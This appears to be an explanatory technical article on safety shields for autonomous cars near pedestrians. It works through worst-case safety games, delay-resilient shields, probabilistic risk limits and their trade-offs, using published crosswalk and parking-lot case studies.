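# Safety shields for autonomous vehicles near pedestrians, and what their simplified models leave out

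## What is a safety shield, and what must it know about pedestrians?

A safety shield is software that checks each command from a machine's controller against a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings. It lets safe commands through and blocks or replaces the rest. Researchers introduced shields for digital hardware in 2015, later applied them to controllers that learn by trial and error, and by 2023 were using them in realistic driving simulators to keep simulated cars from hitting pedestrians.

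Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk where a person is standing. Every half second, a neural network trained to drive issues a command to accelerate, brake or coast. This time it proposes accelerating. The shield looks up whether that is safe given the car's distance from the crosswalk, the car's speed and the person's position. It isn't, so the car brakes instead. If the network had proposed a safe command, the shield would have forwarded it unchanged. The shield makes the same correction whether the network was never trained with pedestrians or learned to put arriving on time first.

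Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built this scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, though their driver was CARLA's standard driving program, altered to be more reckless, and not a learned network. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand. Time runs in steps of half a second. Accelerating adds 1 m/s to the car's speed at each step, and braking takes 1 m/s off. A pedestrian can move 1 m per step in any direction, including towards the car. With p for distance from the crosswalk and v for speed, a situation is unsafe when three conditions hold together:

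v_car > 2 m/s, |p_car − p_ped| < 5 m, and p_ped < p_car

In words, the car is moving faster than a brisk walk, the person is less than 5 m away, and the person is closer to the crosswalk than the car is.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the person and moving at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. Under those rules, leaving out the model's rounding of distances, this situation is not yet unsafe. But if the car accelerates for one step and then brakes as hard as the model allows, it covers 20.5 m in three seconds, while a person walking towards it covers another 6 m. The gap is then 3.5 m and the car is still doing 4 m/s, so the shield has to block the command to accelerate. If the car coasts for one step before it brakes, the gap is still 6.25 m when its speed has dropped to 3 m/s. One step later it is slow enough to fall outside the definition of danger, so the shield allows both coasting and braking.

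The *state variables* are the quantities the model tracks, which in the example are the car's distance, the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. A *state* is one combination of their values, and an *action* is a command the controller can give. The *safety specification* marks some states as unsafe. The *environment model* formally describes how one state leads to the next, given the car's action and the pedestrian's movement. Every environment model is an *abstraction*, because it leaves out some variables (the pedestrian's age, the wetness of the road) and merges many real situations into one state, for instance by rounding distances to the nearest 2 m.

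### Before the controller or after it

The shield in the example is a *post-shield*, which replaces the controller's proposed action if that action is unsafe. A *pre-shield* acts before the controller chooses and gives it a list of allowed actions to pick from. At 30 m and 8 m/s, the allowed actions would be "coast" and "brake".

The choice between them is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a controller that can accept a list of safe actions, and the learner then makes the final choice among them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, notes that several standard learning algorithms have versions that can do this. A post-shield works with almost any controller, including a finished one that nobody intends to retrain. During training, however, overwriting a learner's actions can slow its exploration, and it obscures which action led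 to the reward. If the network chose to accelerate but the car braked, and the outcome was good, the reward belongs to braking. These drawbacks don't matter for the reckless CARLA driver, which was not learning.

Both kinds of shield must be correct, meaning that no controller behind them can break the specification, and should interfere as little as possible. These two demands conflict. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that contains the two fullest pedestrian case studies, Cano Córdoba (2025) describes a useless shield at each extreme. One ignores the controller and always executes some action already known to be safe, so near a crosswalk the car might never stop braking. The other, a transparent shield, forwards every action and so protects nobody. An engineer wants a shield that forbids an action only when every correct shield would have to forbid it. For the worst-case models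 used at the crosswalk, Cano Córdoba proves that such a shield exists whenever the car has any way of staying safe. There is exactly one such pre-shield. Post-shields of this kind all intervene at the same moments and can differ only in which safe action they substitute.

### Why a shield needs a model

The first shields had no model of the outside world. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A real controller might respond to sensors, push buttons, the time of day and the weather, and verifying all of it could be hopeless. But a few rules matter most: the two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a phase in which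 both are red. A small circuit attached to the controller's output can enforce these rules whatever the controller does, changing the output only when a rule would otherwise be broken. Engineers then need to certify only this circuit, or the procedure that generated it.

All of those rules concern the controller's own inputs and outputs, so the shield can detect a violation from those signals. For a car, whether a command is safe also depends on the surroundings: "accelerate" is harmless on an empty street and dangerous 30 m from a pedestrian. By the time the danger is visible in the present state, it may be too late to act. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must be slowed long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened. The shield has to rule out every state from which the car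 can no longer avoid the fall, and identifying those states requires a description of how the car moves.

Their paper brought shields to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. Penalizing unsafe actions through the reward, the obvious alternative, makes them rarer. But the learner must usually take some unsafe actions to find out that they are bad, and even after training there is no guarantee that it will never choose one. In one of their tests, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing when the run ended.

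### Why the model can be small

A controller has to get the passenger to the destination smoothly and in reasonable time, and must handle everything that affects this. A shield only has to prevent unsafe actions, so it can work with less information. In the test just described, the learner received the car's position and heading, while the shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute.

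In another of their examples, a controller must learn to run a hot-water tank on little energy, without being told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The shield needs only four facts: the tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. These facts imply that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres. The shield enforces that limit, and the learner works out how to save energy.

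The model also has to be small, because the method examines every state. The crosswalk model has 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds for the car, which makes 1,071 combinations before the pedestrian is included. Each further variable multiplies the total, so adding eight directions in which the pedestrian might be facing would make the model eight times as large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield for a learner playing PAC-MAN, a computer game in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model includes whether the player has eaten each dot, and has about 10^50 states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10^12 states. That is still so many that the researchers had to compute the shield in pieces.

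For a car near people, the model needs enough information to determine whether the car can slow down in time, given where the person might be by then. This includes the car's position, speed and braking power, the person's position, and some assumption about how people move. The CARLA model represents a pedestrian only by a position and a movement limit of 1 m per step, and does not track which way the person is walking. Cano Córdoba describes a second model, for a self-parking car in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. In that model, walking speeds follow normal distributions that differ for adults, elderly people and children.

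### Worst cases and probabilities

The two models also differ in kind. The crosswalk model is a *safety game*, in which the pedestrian may do anything the rules permit, however unlikely, and the car must still avoid unsafe states. It is called a game because the mathematics treats the pedestrian as an opponent trying to cause a collision. This assumption is unrealistic, but it is useful because a car that is safe against such an opponent is safe against anyone who follows the same rules of movement, without anyone having to estimate how likely each movement is.

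The parking-lot model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. Here the shield blocks an action when the risk of a collision within a set number of steps, the *horizon*, is too high.

An MDP becomes a game when an opponent, rather than chance, chooses what happens. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone in wind. In the MDP, a drone that flies north from a certain cell of the map moves north as intended with probability p and is blown sideways into a building with probability 1 − p. This may be acceptable if gusts are rare enough, but it is forbidden in the game, where the opponent can always choose the gust.

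Jansen and colleagues introduced the probabilistic version because in many settings no behaviour is free of all risk, so an absolute shield would leave the controller with no permitted actions. They suggest that an autonomous taxi might instead have to keep its probability of collision below 0.5%. They also tested shielding on PAC-MAN. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because the shield looked ten steps ahead and the ghosts could surround the player more slowly than that.

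### A guarantee relative to the model

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot avert the resulting danger. Their survey appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields, and its authors include several of the inventors of shielding.

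The proof of safety covers only worlds that behave as the abstraction describes. Alshiekh and colleagues turn a specification and an abstraction into a game, and they score any play in which the world does something the abstraction rules out as a win for the controller. This convention is reasonable, since no one can plan against moves that the rules exclude, and most games would be unwinnable without it. But if a pedestrian does something the model rules out, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the street. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the abstraction includes all the behaviour that matters.

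In the crosswalk example, a jogging pedestrian is enough to make the shield fail. At 30 m and 8 m/s, the shield allowed the car to coast, on the assumption that a person covers at most 1 m in half a second. If the person instead jogs towards the car at 3 m/s, they cover 1.5 m per step. The car coasts for one step, then brakes continuously, and after three seconds the gap is 3.25 m with the car still moving at 3 m/s. That state is unsafe, and once the car had coasted, no braking within the model's limits could have prevented it. A real car might still stop in time, because Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately gave their modelled car weaker brakes than the simulated one, which could compensate for underestimating the pedestrian's speed.

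Other omissions have no such safety margin. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can ensure that the car never enters a state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly. If the vision system classifies the person at the crosswalk as a signpost, the shield starts its calculation from a state with no pedestrian, where accelerating counts as safe.

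## How is a shield built to withstand any pedestrian movement?

Checking one situation by hand, such as a car 30 m from a person, takes a few lines of arithmetic. But a shield needs an answer for every combination of car distance, car speed and pedestrian position, and each answer has to hold however the person moves. Listing every possible walk would be slow, since even a person who could only step forward, step back or stand still would have 2,187 possible walks over seven time steps. Shield designers therefore start from the unsafe states and work backwards.

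### Working backwards from the unsafe states

In each half-second step of the crosswalk game, the car picks a command, the pedestrian picks a movement, and the two choices determine the next state. Könighofer and colleagues describe the usual procedure for solving such a game. An algorithm keeps a list of dangerous states, which at first holds only the unsafe ones. It then searches for states in which the pedestrian can answer every command with a movement that leads to a state on the list. It adds these states to the list and searches again. When a search finds nothing new, the list has reached a *fixpoint* and is complete. The remaining states make up the *winning region*, from which the car can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the pedestrian does.

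The first few rounds are easy to follow in the crosswalk example if we ignore the model's rounding of distances. Suppose a car is moving at 4 m/s with a person 7 m ahead. This state is not unsafe, because the gap is more than 5 m. But even if the car brakes, it travels 1.75 m in the next half second, and the person can step 1 m closer. The gap is then 4.25 m and the car is still moving at 3 m/s, which is unsafe. Coasting or accelerating would leave a smaller gap at a higher speed, so the first round adds this state to the list.

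The second round adds a car at 5 m/s with a person 10 m ahead. Braking is again the best command, but it can leave the car at 4 m/s with a gap of 6.75 m, a state already listed in the first round. In the same way, the third round adds a car at 6 m/s with a person 14 m ahead. Every braking step takes off 1 m/s and the fastest modelled car travels at 20 m/s, so the additions soon end.

The shield allows a command only if the car will stay in the winning region whatever the pedestrian does next. Some commands can be unsafe even when the current state is safe. For example, if the car is moving at 3 m/s and the pedestrian is 6 m ahead, braking slows the car to 2 m/s, a speed at which no state counts as unsafe. Coasting could leave the car moving at 3 m/s with a gap of 3.5 m, so the shield forbids it. By construction, every state in the region has at least one command that keeps the car inside,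 so the shield always has a command to allow as long as the model's assumptions hold. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of states and commands.

The rule also forbids relying on luck. Suppose the car speeds towards a pedestrian who happens to step back in time. No unsafe state occurs, and Cano Córdoba shows that an earlier formal definition of shields would have allowed this run. Under the thesis's definition, the shield must intervene as soon as a command would take the car out of the winning region, because outside it safety depends on what the pedestrian does.

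### The rules at the crosswalk

If a is the car's acceleration, which is +2, 0 or −2 m/s² for the three commands, then one half-second step changes the car's distance p from the crosswalk and its speed v as follows:

p_next = p − 0.5v − 0.125a

v_next = v + 0.5a

The model doesn't track the pedestrian's speed or heading, so a person can walk 1 m towards the car in one half-second step and 1 m away from it in the next, without taking time to turn. That is 2 m/s, faster than most people walk. The published rule for unsafe states compares only distances from the crosswalk, so a person 4 m ahead of the car counts the same on the pavement as in the car's lane.

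A state is unsafe only if the car is moving at more than 2 m/s. Some condition like this is necessary because the modelled pedestrian can walk up to a stationary car and touch it, and the modelled car cannot reverse. If contact itself were unsafe, a pedestrian could always cause it, and the winning region would lose almost every state in which somebody stands ahead of the car.

Because of the speed condition, a car that rolls into someone at 2 m/s, about 7 km/h, has not violated the specification. A car that hits a person level with it or behind it has not violated it either, at any speed, because the rule covers only people who are closer to the crosswalk than the car is. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report no violations in their simulations, which is a weaker finding than that the car never touched anyone.

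### What weak brakes and a hostile pedestrian cost

With the model's brakes, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) takes 4 seconds to slow to 2 m/s and covers 24 m on the way. In that time the person can walk 8 m towards it. With the 5 m zone added, the car has to start braking when the person is 37 m away.

The game allows a slightly smaller gap than this sum. It checks only the end of each step, and the last check at which the car is still too fast comes after seven steps, when it is moving at 3 m/s. By then the car has covered 22.75 m and the person 7 m. Adding the 5 m zone gives 34.75 m, the gap at which the shield takes over if the car hasn't begun to brake.

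A real car stops much faster. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give no braking figure for the simulated car, but 8 m/s² is a reasonable round number for a hard stop on a dry road. At that rate the car slows from 10 m/s to 2 m/s in one second and 6 m. The person can walk 2 m in that second, so the same sum gives a required gap of 13 m instead of 37 m. Of the 24 m difference, 18 m is extra braking distance and 6 m is the extra distance the person can walk while the car brakes. The difference grows with speed. At 15 m/s the required gap is about 22 m with real braking and 73 m in the game. At 19 m/s the gap required in the game is 109 m, more than the 100 m of road in the model.

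The weak brakes compensate for a mismatch between the game and the simulator. CARLA moves the car continuously while the game moves it in half-second jumps, so no list of discrete states can match the simulator exactly. The researchers overstated acceleration and understated braking so that the likely errors would be on the cautious side. As a result, the shield interferes with drivers who are doing nothing wrong. A careful driver who plans to stop from 10 m/s at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 17 m and has no reason to brake at 35 m, but the shield would overrule this driver as well as the reckless one. It is still the least intrusive correct shield for this model, but the model's car has much worse brakes than the simulator's.

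The rest of the caution comes from assuming a hostile pedestrian. In the sum for the weak-braked car, 8 of the 37 m allow for the person walking straight at the car for 4 seconds, which people rarely do. In game theory, *chicken* is a contest in which two parties head for the same spot, each hoping that the other will yield, though both would rather yield than crash. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that a turn-based version of this game can explain how pedestrians behaved towards a physical autonomous vehicle in a controlled experiment. In the safety game, the pedestrian's goal is a collision, which is the pedestrian's worst outcome in chicken.

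A shield based on the game of chicken could let the car come closer before braking. But its guarantee would depend on each person wanting to avoid the crash and judging the car's speed correctly, and a small child or a drunk adult may not. The worst-case model doesn't rely on these assumptions, which is the main argument for using it even though the car must brake earlier.

### Acting on an old picture

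The design so far assumes that the shield receives the current state. In practice, sensors take time to collect data, computer vision takes time to detect a person, and the result takes time to reach the shield. If the total delay is one step, the shield has to check the current command using data that is half a second old.

The current state could then be any of several. Suppose the last picture showed the car at 10 m/s with a person 45 m ahead, and the car has been braking since. It is easy to calculate that the car has advanced 4.75 m and slowed to 9 m/s, but the person's movement is unknown, so the gap is somewhere between 39.25 m and 41.25 m. A *delay-resilient* shield allows a command only if it is safe for every state still possible.

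This calculation works because the shield stores the commands issued since the picture was taken. Without the stored command, the car could have braked, coasted or accelerated, and its speed could be 9, 10 or 11 m/s. In an ordinary safety game, the shield needs only the current state. Under delay it usually needs memory too, and Cano Córdoba proves a lower limit on how much. If the car starts k steps from the edge of the winning region and the delay is δ steps, the shield has to store at least δ − k + 1 past commands. With a delay of three steps and the edge two steps away, it has to store at least two.

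At a steady 10 m/s and a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car has travelled 15 m since the picture was taken, and the person may have come 3 m closer. The shield must therefore brake by the time the picture shows a gap of 52.75 m, whereas 34.75 m would be enough with current information. The shield can subtract the car's 15 m exactly, so only the person's 3 m are uncertain, and they add far less to the required gap than the weak brakes do.

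At a crosswalk, braking is nearly always right in every possible state. Elsewhere, different possible states can require opposite commands. Suppose the shielded car and another car are approaching a crossing. The shielded car should brake if the other car is early, to let it through, and accelerate if the other car is late, to get clear. A car with current information could choose correctly in either state, so each state is safe by itself, but no single command is right for both.

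A controller that receives delayed observations can sometimes use its past commands to work out the current position. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) gives a small game in which the delayed observation leaves two positions possible, with a different command fatal in each. The controller can look further back, at how play reached the position it observed, to work out which command it must have given next and therefore where play is now.

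When a player receives information late, it is possible that neither player has a winning strategy. *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each write down a 0 or a 1 in every round, and the second player wins by always writing the same digit as the first. This is easy if the second player sees the first's latest digit before writing. If the second player has to write before seeing it, no strategy guarantees a win for either player, since the second player might guess wrong or might keep guessing correctly. In games with full information, by contrast, one player always has a winning strategy. So if an engineer finds that no shield exists for a delayed game, the car cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision, but a pedestrian may not be able to force one either.

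### Solving the game one delay at a time

Making the stored commands part of the state turns a delayed game into an ordinary one. This is simple, but it multiplies the number of states. With three commands and a delay of three steps, there are 27 possible queues of stored commands, so the game has 27 times as many states. For a robot with 25 commands and the same delay, it has 15,625 times as many.

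Chen and colleagues proposed an algorithm that handles the delays in increasing order. It first solves the game without delay, using the backward procedure, to get a table of allowed commands for each state. For a delay of one step, it takes each observed state together with the stored command and finds every state that could come next, one for each movement the environment might make. It keeps only the commands that the first table lists for all of those next states. It then builds the table for two steps from the table for one step in the same way, and continues up to the longest delay the engineers want to cover.

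If no command survives the comparison, the algorithm keeps the result correct by going back and forbidding the earlier command that would have led to this dead end. Between rounds, it also keeps the tables small by deleting every state from which the car can no longer win. This deletion is safe because, as Fränzle and colleagues note, a controller that can win with some delay can also win with any shorter one. In the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially with the delay, but in the benchmarks of Chen and colleagues, even a simple version of the algorithm beat the best general-purpose tools once the delays were more than trivial. Chen and colleagues also extended the method to handle messages that arrive in the wrong order and a limited number of lost messages.

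With a delay of three steps, the shield receives no observations for the first 1.5 seconds of a drive, so the algorithm also computes which initial commands are safe to give without them.

All of this assumes that time moves in steps. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) studies real-time games, in which a controller schedules an action that takes effect after a known delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues had named such games as a promising next step for shields.

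### Choosing the replacement

The table lists which commands are safe. When a post-shield replaces an unsafe command, it also needs a rule for choosing among the safe ones. A good choice can avoid interventions later. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two scores for comparing states.

A state's *robustness* is the number of steps from it to the nearest unsafe state. Its *controllability* is the longest delay under which the car could still stay safe from there. Since the shield doesn't have the current state, it averages the score over all the states the car might be in after each candidate command, treating every possible course of events as equally likely. It picks the command with the highest average. The averaging affects only the choice between safe commands, so a poor estimate of how people move can cause extra interventions but cannot weaken the safety guarantee.

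The two scores, controllability and robustness, usually agree. In one worked example in the thesis, a robot on a small grid must avoid two forbidden squares, and only two of its five commands are safe. Controllability narrowly favours moving left over moving up, by 74/26 to 73/26, while robustness favours moving up. But Cano Córdoba proves that the gap between the scores can be arbitrarily large in either direction. If the environment has only one possible move in every state, a shield with memory can always reconstruct the present, so it can tolerate any delay even in a state right next to danger. In the opposite case, danger is many steps away, but on every route there the shield can no longer determine which of two positions it is in.

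Robustness takes much less computation than controllability because it needs only one search through the states. Computing controllability requires solving the delayed game for every delay up to a chosen limit, which was three steps in these experiments. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used robustness for the CARLA shields. The choice between the two measures matters less at a crosswalk than for a robot in a maze, because the car has only three commands and braking is safe whenever any command is.

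### What happened in CARLA

Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay, and 9, 34 and 119 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. The second and third steps of delay each multiplied the time by between 3 and 4, roughly as expected, since every extra stored command triples the number of queues. A similar game with two cars at a crossing took up to 167 seconds. All of these computations ran on a desktop computer and are done before the drive begins. On the road the shield is a lookup table, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe its runtime overhead as negligible on a conference poster about the work.

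In the simulator, the shields braked earlier as the delay grew, as the theory predicts. In the two-car game, the shield without delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shields switched on and off several times during one approach, which a passenger would presumably notice. According to the researchers, the shield brakes in case the other driver does the worst thing possible, releases the brake when the next observation shows that this did not happen, and repeats this a moment later.

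The car at the crosswalk occasionally entered states for which the shield's table contained no safe command. In theory these states should be unreachable, since the shield never lets the car leave the winning region. Cano Córdoba attributes this to rounding errors, which a finer grid is expected to make negligible, and acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined when the world differs from the model. The specification still held in every run, and the simulated car's spare braking power is a likely reason.

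These runs are encouraging but weak evidence that the shield works. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the number of crosswalk runs, and the published crosswalk results show where the shield intervened but not how often an unshielded car would have hit someone.

### Counting the cost on a grid

The CARLA experiments do not measure how much the shield slows the journey, but a simpler experiment measures a similar loss of performance. A robot collects treasures in a small maze with four dead ends while a child chases it, partly at random, and the shield has to prevent collisions. The child moves one square at a time. The robot can move up to two squares in a straight line, or three in an L shape, which gives it 25 commands and partly compensates for seeing the child late. Each treasure is worth one point. The figures below are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

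| | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Score, post-shield (robustness) | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score, post-shield (controllability) | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, post-shield (robustness) | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, post-shield (controllability) | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

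A delay of three steps lowers the robot's score by between a third and two fifths, depending on the shield. Most of the drop comes from the first step of delay. As at the crosswalk, the score drops because the shield has to keep more distance when the child's position is less certain.

The pre-shield scores best at every delay and also intervenes the most. For a pre-shield, an intervention means that the robot's preferred command was not on the list of safe ones. The robot then picks the best remaining command for reaching the treasure, which tends to keep it near the child. A post-shield instead moves the robot away from danger, so it intervenes less often, but the detour lowers the score. The two post-shields perform similarly. The controllability shield intervenes slightly less often at short delays, but this advantage disappears at a delay of three steps.

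The child in this game chases the robot, so the worst-case assumption is closer to the truth here than it would be for most people at a crosswalk. On a real street, more of the caution would be unnecessary, which Cano Córdoba's thesis lists among the method's main limitations. Users can lose trust in a car that seems too cautious, and delays make it more cautious still. Cano Córdoba leaves open whether worst-case shielding is viable for driving. The conservative model also had to be tuned by hand, and would need retuning for each new application.

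Better brakes in the model would recover much of the lost distance, but the shield would still treat unlikely pedestrian movements the same as likely ones, because a worst-case game does not distinguish between them. At 10 m/s, the shield takes control when the car is about 35 m from a person who has been standing at the kerb for a minute looking at a phone, just as it would for someone running into the road.

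## How does a shield decide how much collision risk to allow?

A worst-case shield only makes the car brake early at a quiet crosswalk, but it can bring the car almost to a halt in a busy parking lot. Under the crosswalk rules, 4 m/s (14 km/h) is already too fast with a person 7 m ahead, so the car can never reach that speed if somebody is always within 7 m of the front bumper.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that occasional equipment failures are harder to handle. Suppose the brakes fail once in a million uses. If the safety game includes this fault, the opponent can trigger it every time, so a moving car with a person ahead may have no safe command. If the game leaves the fault out, the shield treats the brakes as perfect.

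A Markov decision process (MDP) gives each outcome a probability instead. At 10 m/s, the crosswalk shield takes over at a gap of 34.75 m, partly because the person might step towards the car seven times in a row. If each step towards the car has a probability of one in five, independently of the others, the probability of all seven is 1 in 78,125. A shield that tolerates small risks can ignore this case. The figure is too low for real people, because someone who has taken three steps towards the car will probably take a fourth. But even a much higher probability could be small enough to ignore.

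### Computing the lowest risk

The shield needs a collision risk for every command in every state. An algorithm computes these risks for a horizon of one step, then two steps, and so on up to k steps. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that command a leads from state s to state s′. Then:

risk_k(s, a) = the sum over all s′ of P(s, a, s′) × risk_(k−1)(s′)

risk_k(s) = the smallest risk_k(s, a) over all commands a

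An unsafe state has risk 1 at every horizon, and every other state has risk 0 when no steps remain. Computing time grows in proportion to the numbers of states, commands and steps.

Suppose the horizon is ten steps and a car is approaching a person. If the car brakes, it has a 0.2% chance of a collision in the next half second. If it avoids a collision, it reaches a state where the lowest risk over the remaining nine steps is 0.8%. The total risk of braking is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.008, or about 1%. Coasting has a 0.5% chance of an immediate collision and otherwise leads to a state with a 2% risk, for a total of 2.5%. For accelerating, the two figures are 2% and 8%, and the total is 9.8%. Braking is the safest command, so the state's lowest risk is 1%.

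The 9.8% risk for accelerating assumes that the car takes the safest action in each of the nine later steps. Jansen and colleagues also considered assuming that the controller always makes the worst choice afterwards. A limit on the risk calculated this way would hold whatever the controller did next, but it could leave the car with no permitted command.

The horizon is finite because almost any risk, repeated for long enough, becomes nearly certain to cause a collision. If even the safest command carries a 0.1% risk in each half-second step, the cumulative risk is about 1% after ten steps and 63% after 1,000 steps, a little over eight minutes. With an infinite horizon, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as a worst-case one. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

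### Three rules for one state

An *absolute limit* blocks any command whose collision risk is above a set value. With a limit of 5%, the shield in the example allows braking and coasting but not accelerating. The rule is easy to explain, but in some states even the safest command exceeds the limit. The shield then needs a fallback, such as a fixed emergency action or the safest command available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a slightly looser fallback that also allows commands whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

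Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule for this reason: where every command is dangerous, one may still be much safer than the others. Their rule, the *collision ratio*, compares collision probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call this kind of shield multiplicative. It allows a command if

factor × risk of the command ≤ lowest risk

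With a factor of 0.9 and a lowest risk of 1%, the shield sets a collision risk limit of 1% / 0.9, or about 1.1%, which only braking meets.

The *avoidance ratio*, which Cano Córdoba uses for the parking-lot shield, compares the probabilities of avoiding a collision:

1 − risk of the command ≥ factor × (1 − lowest risk)

Braking has a 99% chance of avoiding a collision. With a factor of 0.9, the shield allows any command with at least an 89.1% chance of avoiding one, which is a collision risk of up to 10.9%. All three commands pass, including accelerating, which is almost ten times as risky as braking.

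The two ratios differ most where the car could be nearly safe, as these limits for a factor of 0.9 show:

| Lowest available risk | Highest risk allowed by the collision ratio | Highest risk allowed by the avoidance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 19% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 55% |

If a command with no risk exists, a shield using the collision ratio forbids every command with any risk, so it is as strict as a worst-case shield. A shield using the avoidance ratio instead allows roughly ten extra percentage points of risk when the lowest available risk is small. To limit the risk to 1.1% in the example, an engineer would need to set the avoidance ratio's factor to about 0.999.

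The two are easy to confuse, and the thesis's example does not match its formula. With a factor of 0.5 and a lowest collision risk of 10%, Cano Córdoba describes an action as safe enough if danger "can be avoided with a 20% probability". The formula requires a probability of at least 45%, half of 90%, so the shield would allow a collision risk of up to 55%. The 20% is probably meant as a collision risk, and it would be the right limit for the collision ratio, since 10% divided by 0.5 is 20%. The formula is the version to follow because the thesis uses it in its proofs and again for the parking lot.

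### Choosing the number

Könighofer and colleagues tested absolute limits of 0%, 3% and 5% on a simulated delivery drone, with a horizon of 20 steps. In each cell of the map, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a limit of 0%, it flew all the way round and earned less reward in the end. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training, but the drones with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded drone and the one with a limit of 0%.

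Once the risks are in a lookup table, the limit can be changed without new computation. Jansen and colleagues propose raising it when the controller stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. This is useful for a game character stuck in a corner, but a car stuck behind a crowd would accept more and more risk to the people in front of it. Near pedestrians, the limit would at least need a firm maximum.

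### Small risks add up

All three rules judge one command at a time. Könighofer and colleagues use a small example to show that this does not limit the risk of a whole journey. A controller makes four decisions in a row, each time choosing between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 10% chance of ending in a bad state. The specification allows a total risk of 10% over the four decisions.

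At the first decision, the shield allows B because the controller could take A from then on and stay within 10%. As long as nothing bad happens, the shield allows B at the second, third and fourth decisions for the same reason. A controller that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, although the specification allows only 10%.

A shield could instead remember that the controller has already taken B and block it from then on. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this because such methods are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, blocking actions because of earlier risks that led to no harm. Their choice makes some sense, since the danger to a pedestrian is over once the car has passed safely. But a regulator may be concerned with the total number of collisions across a fleet.

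The total collision risk can even approach certainty. In an example from Cano Córdoba's thesis, an agent can repeat a risky action any number of times. Put in terms of driving, a car next to a person can stop, which has a 1% risk of collision and ends the encounter, or edge forward, which has a 10% risk and otherwise leaves the situation unchanged. With a factor of 0.9, the avoidance ratio allows the car to edge forward every time. If the controller edges forward 99% of the time, the total risk is 91%. If it does so 99.9% of the time, the total is 99%. With a stricter factor, the total can still approach certainty, but it takes more attempts.

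A shield can limit the total risk by dividing a fixed allowance among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that the total risk stays within the allowance if the limits for the individual steps add up to no more than that amount. The proof requires a backup controller that is safe enough from the start, and the shield checks each proposed action on the assumption that the backup takes over afterwards. The drawback is that each step gets a very small allowance. If a journey has 1,000 decisions and a total limit of 0.5%, an equal division allows each decision a risk of 1 in 200,000. The shares can be unequal, but any risk the shield allows near one pedestrian is unavailable near the next.

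### Why no shield can have both guarantees

A worst-case shield can guarantee safety without ever interfering with a controller that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot, in general, do both once the specification allows some risk. Their proof concerns *policies*, which are complete plans for what a controller would do in every situation.

The model in the proof has only five states. In driving terms, suppose a car enters one of two streets at random, each with a probability of 50%. On either street, the controller can choose a harmless command or one that is certain to cause a collision. The specification allows a total collision risk of 50%, which is far too high for a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple.

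A policy that is dangerous on only one street, left or right, has a total risk of 50%, so it satisfies the specification. A policy that is dangerous on both streets has a total risk of 100%.

Suppose the car is on the left street and the controller proposes the dangerous command. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the acceptable policy that is dangerous only on the left. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the dangerous command on the right street, or the total risk could reach 100%. That interferes with the acceptable policy that is dangerous only on the right. The correct decision depends on what the controller would have done on the other street, which the shield never observes. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to every limit strictly between 0% and 100%.

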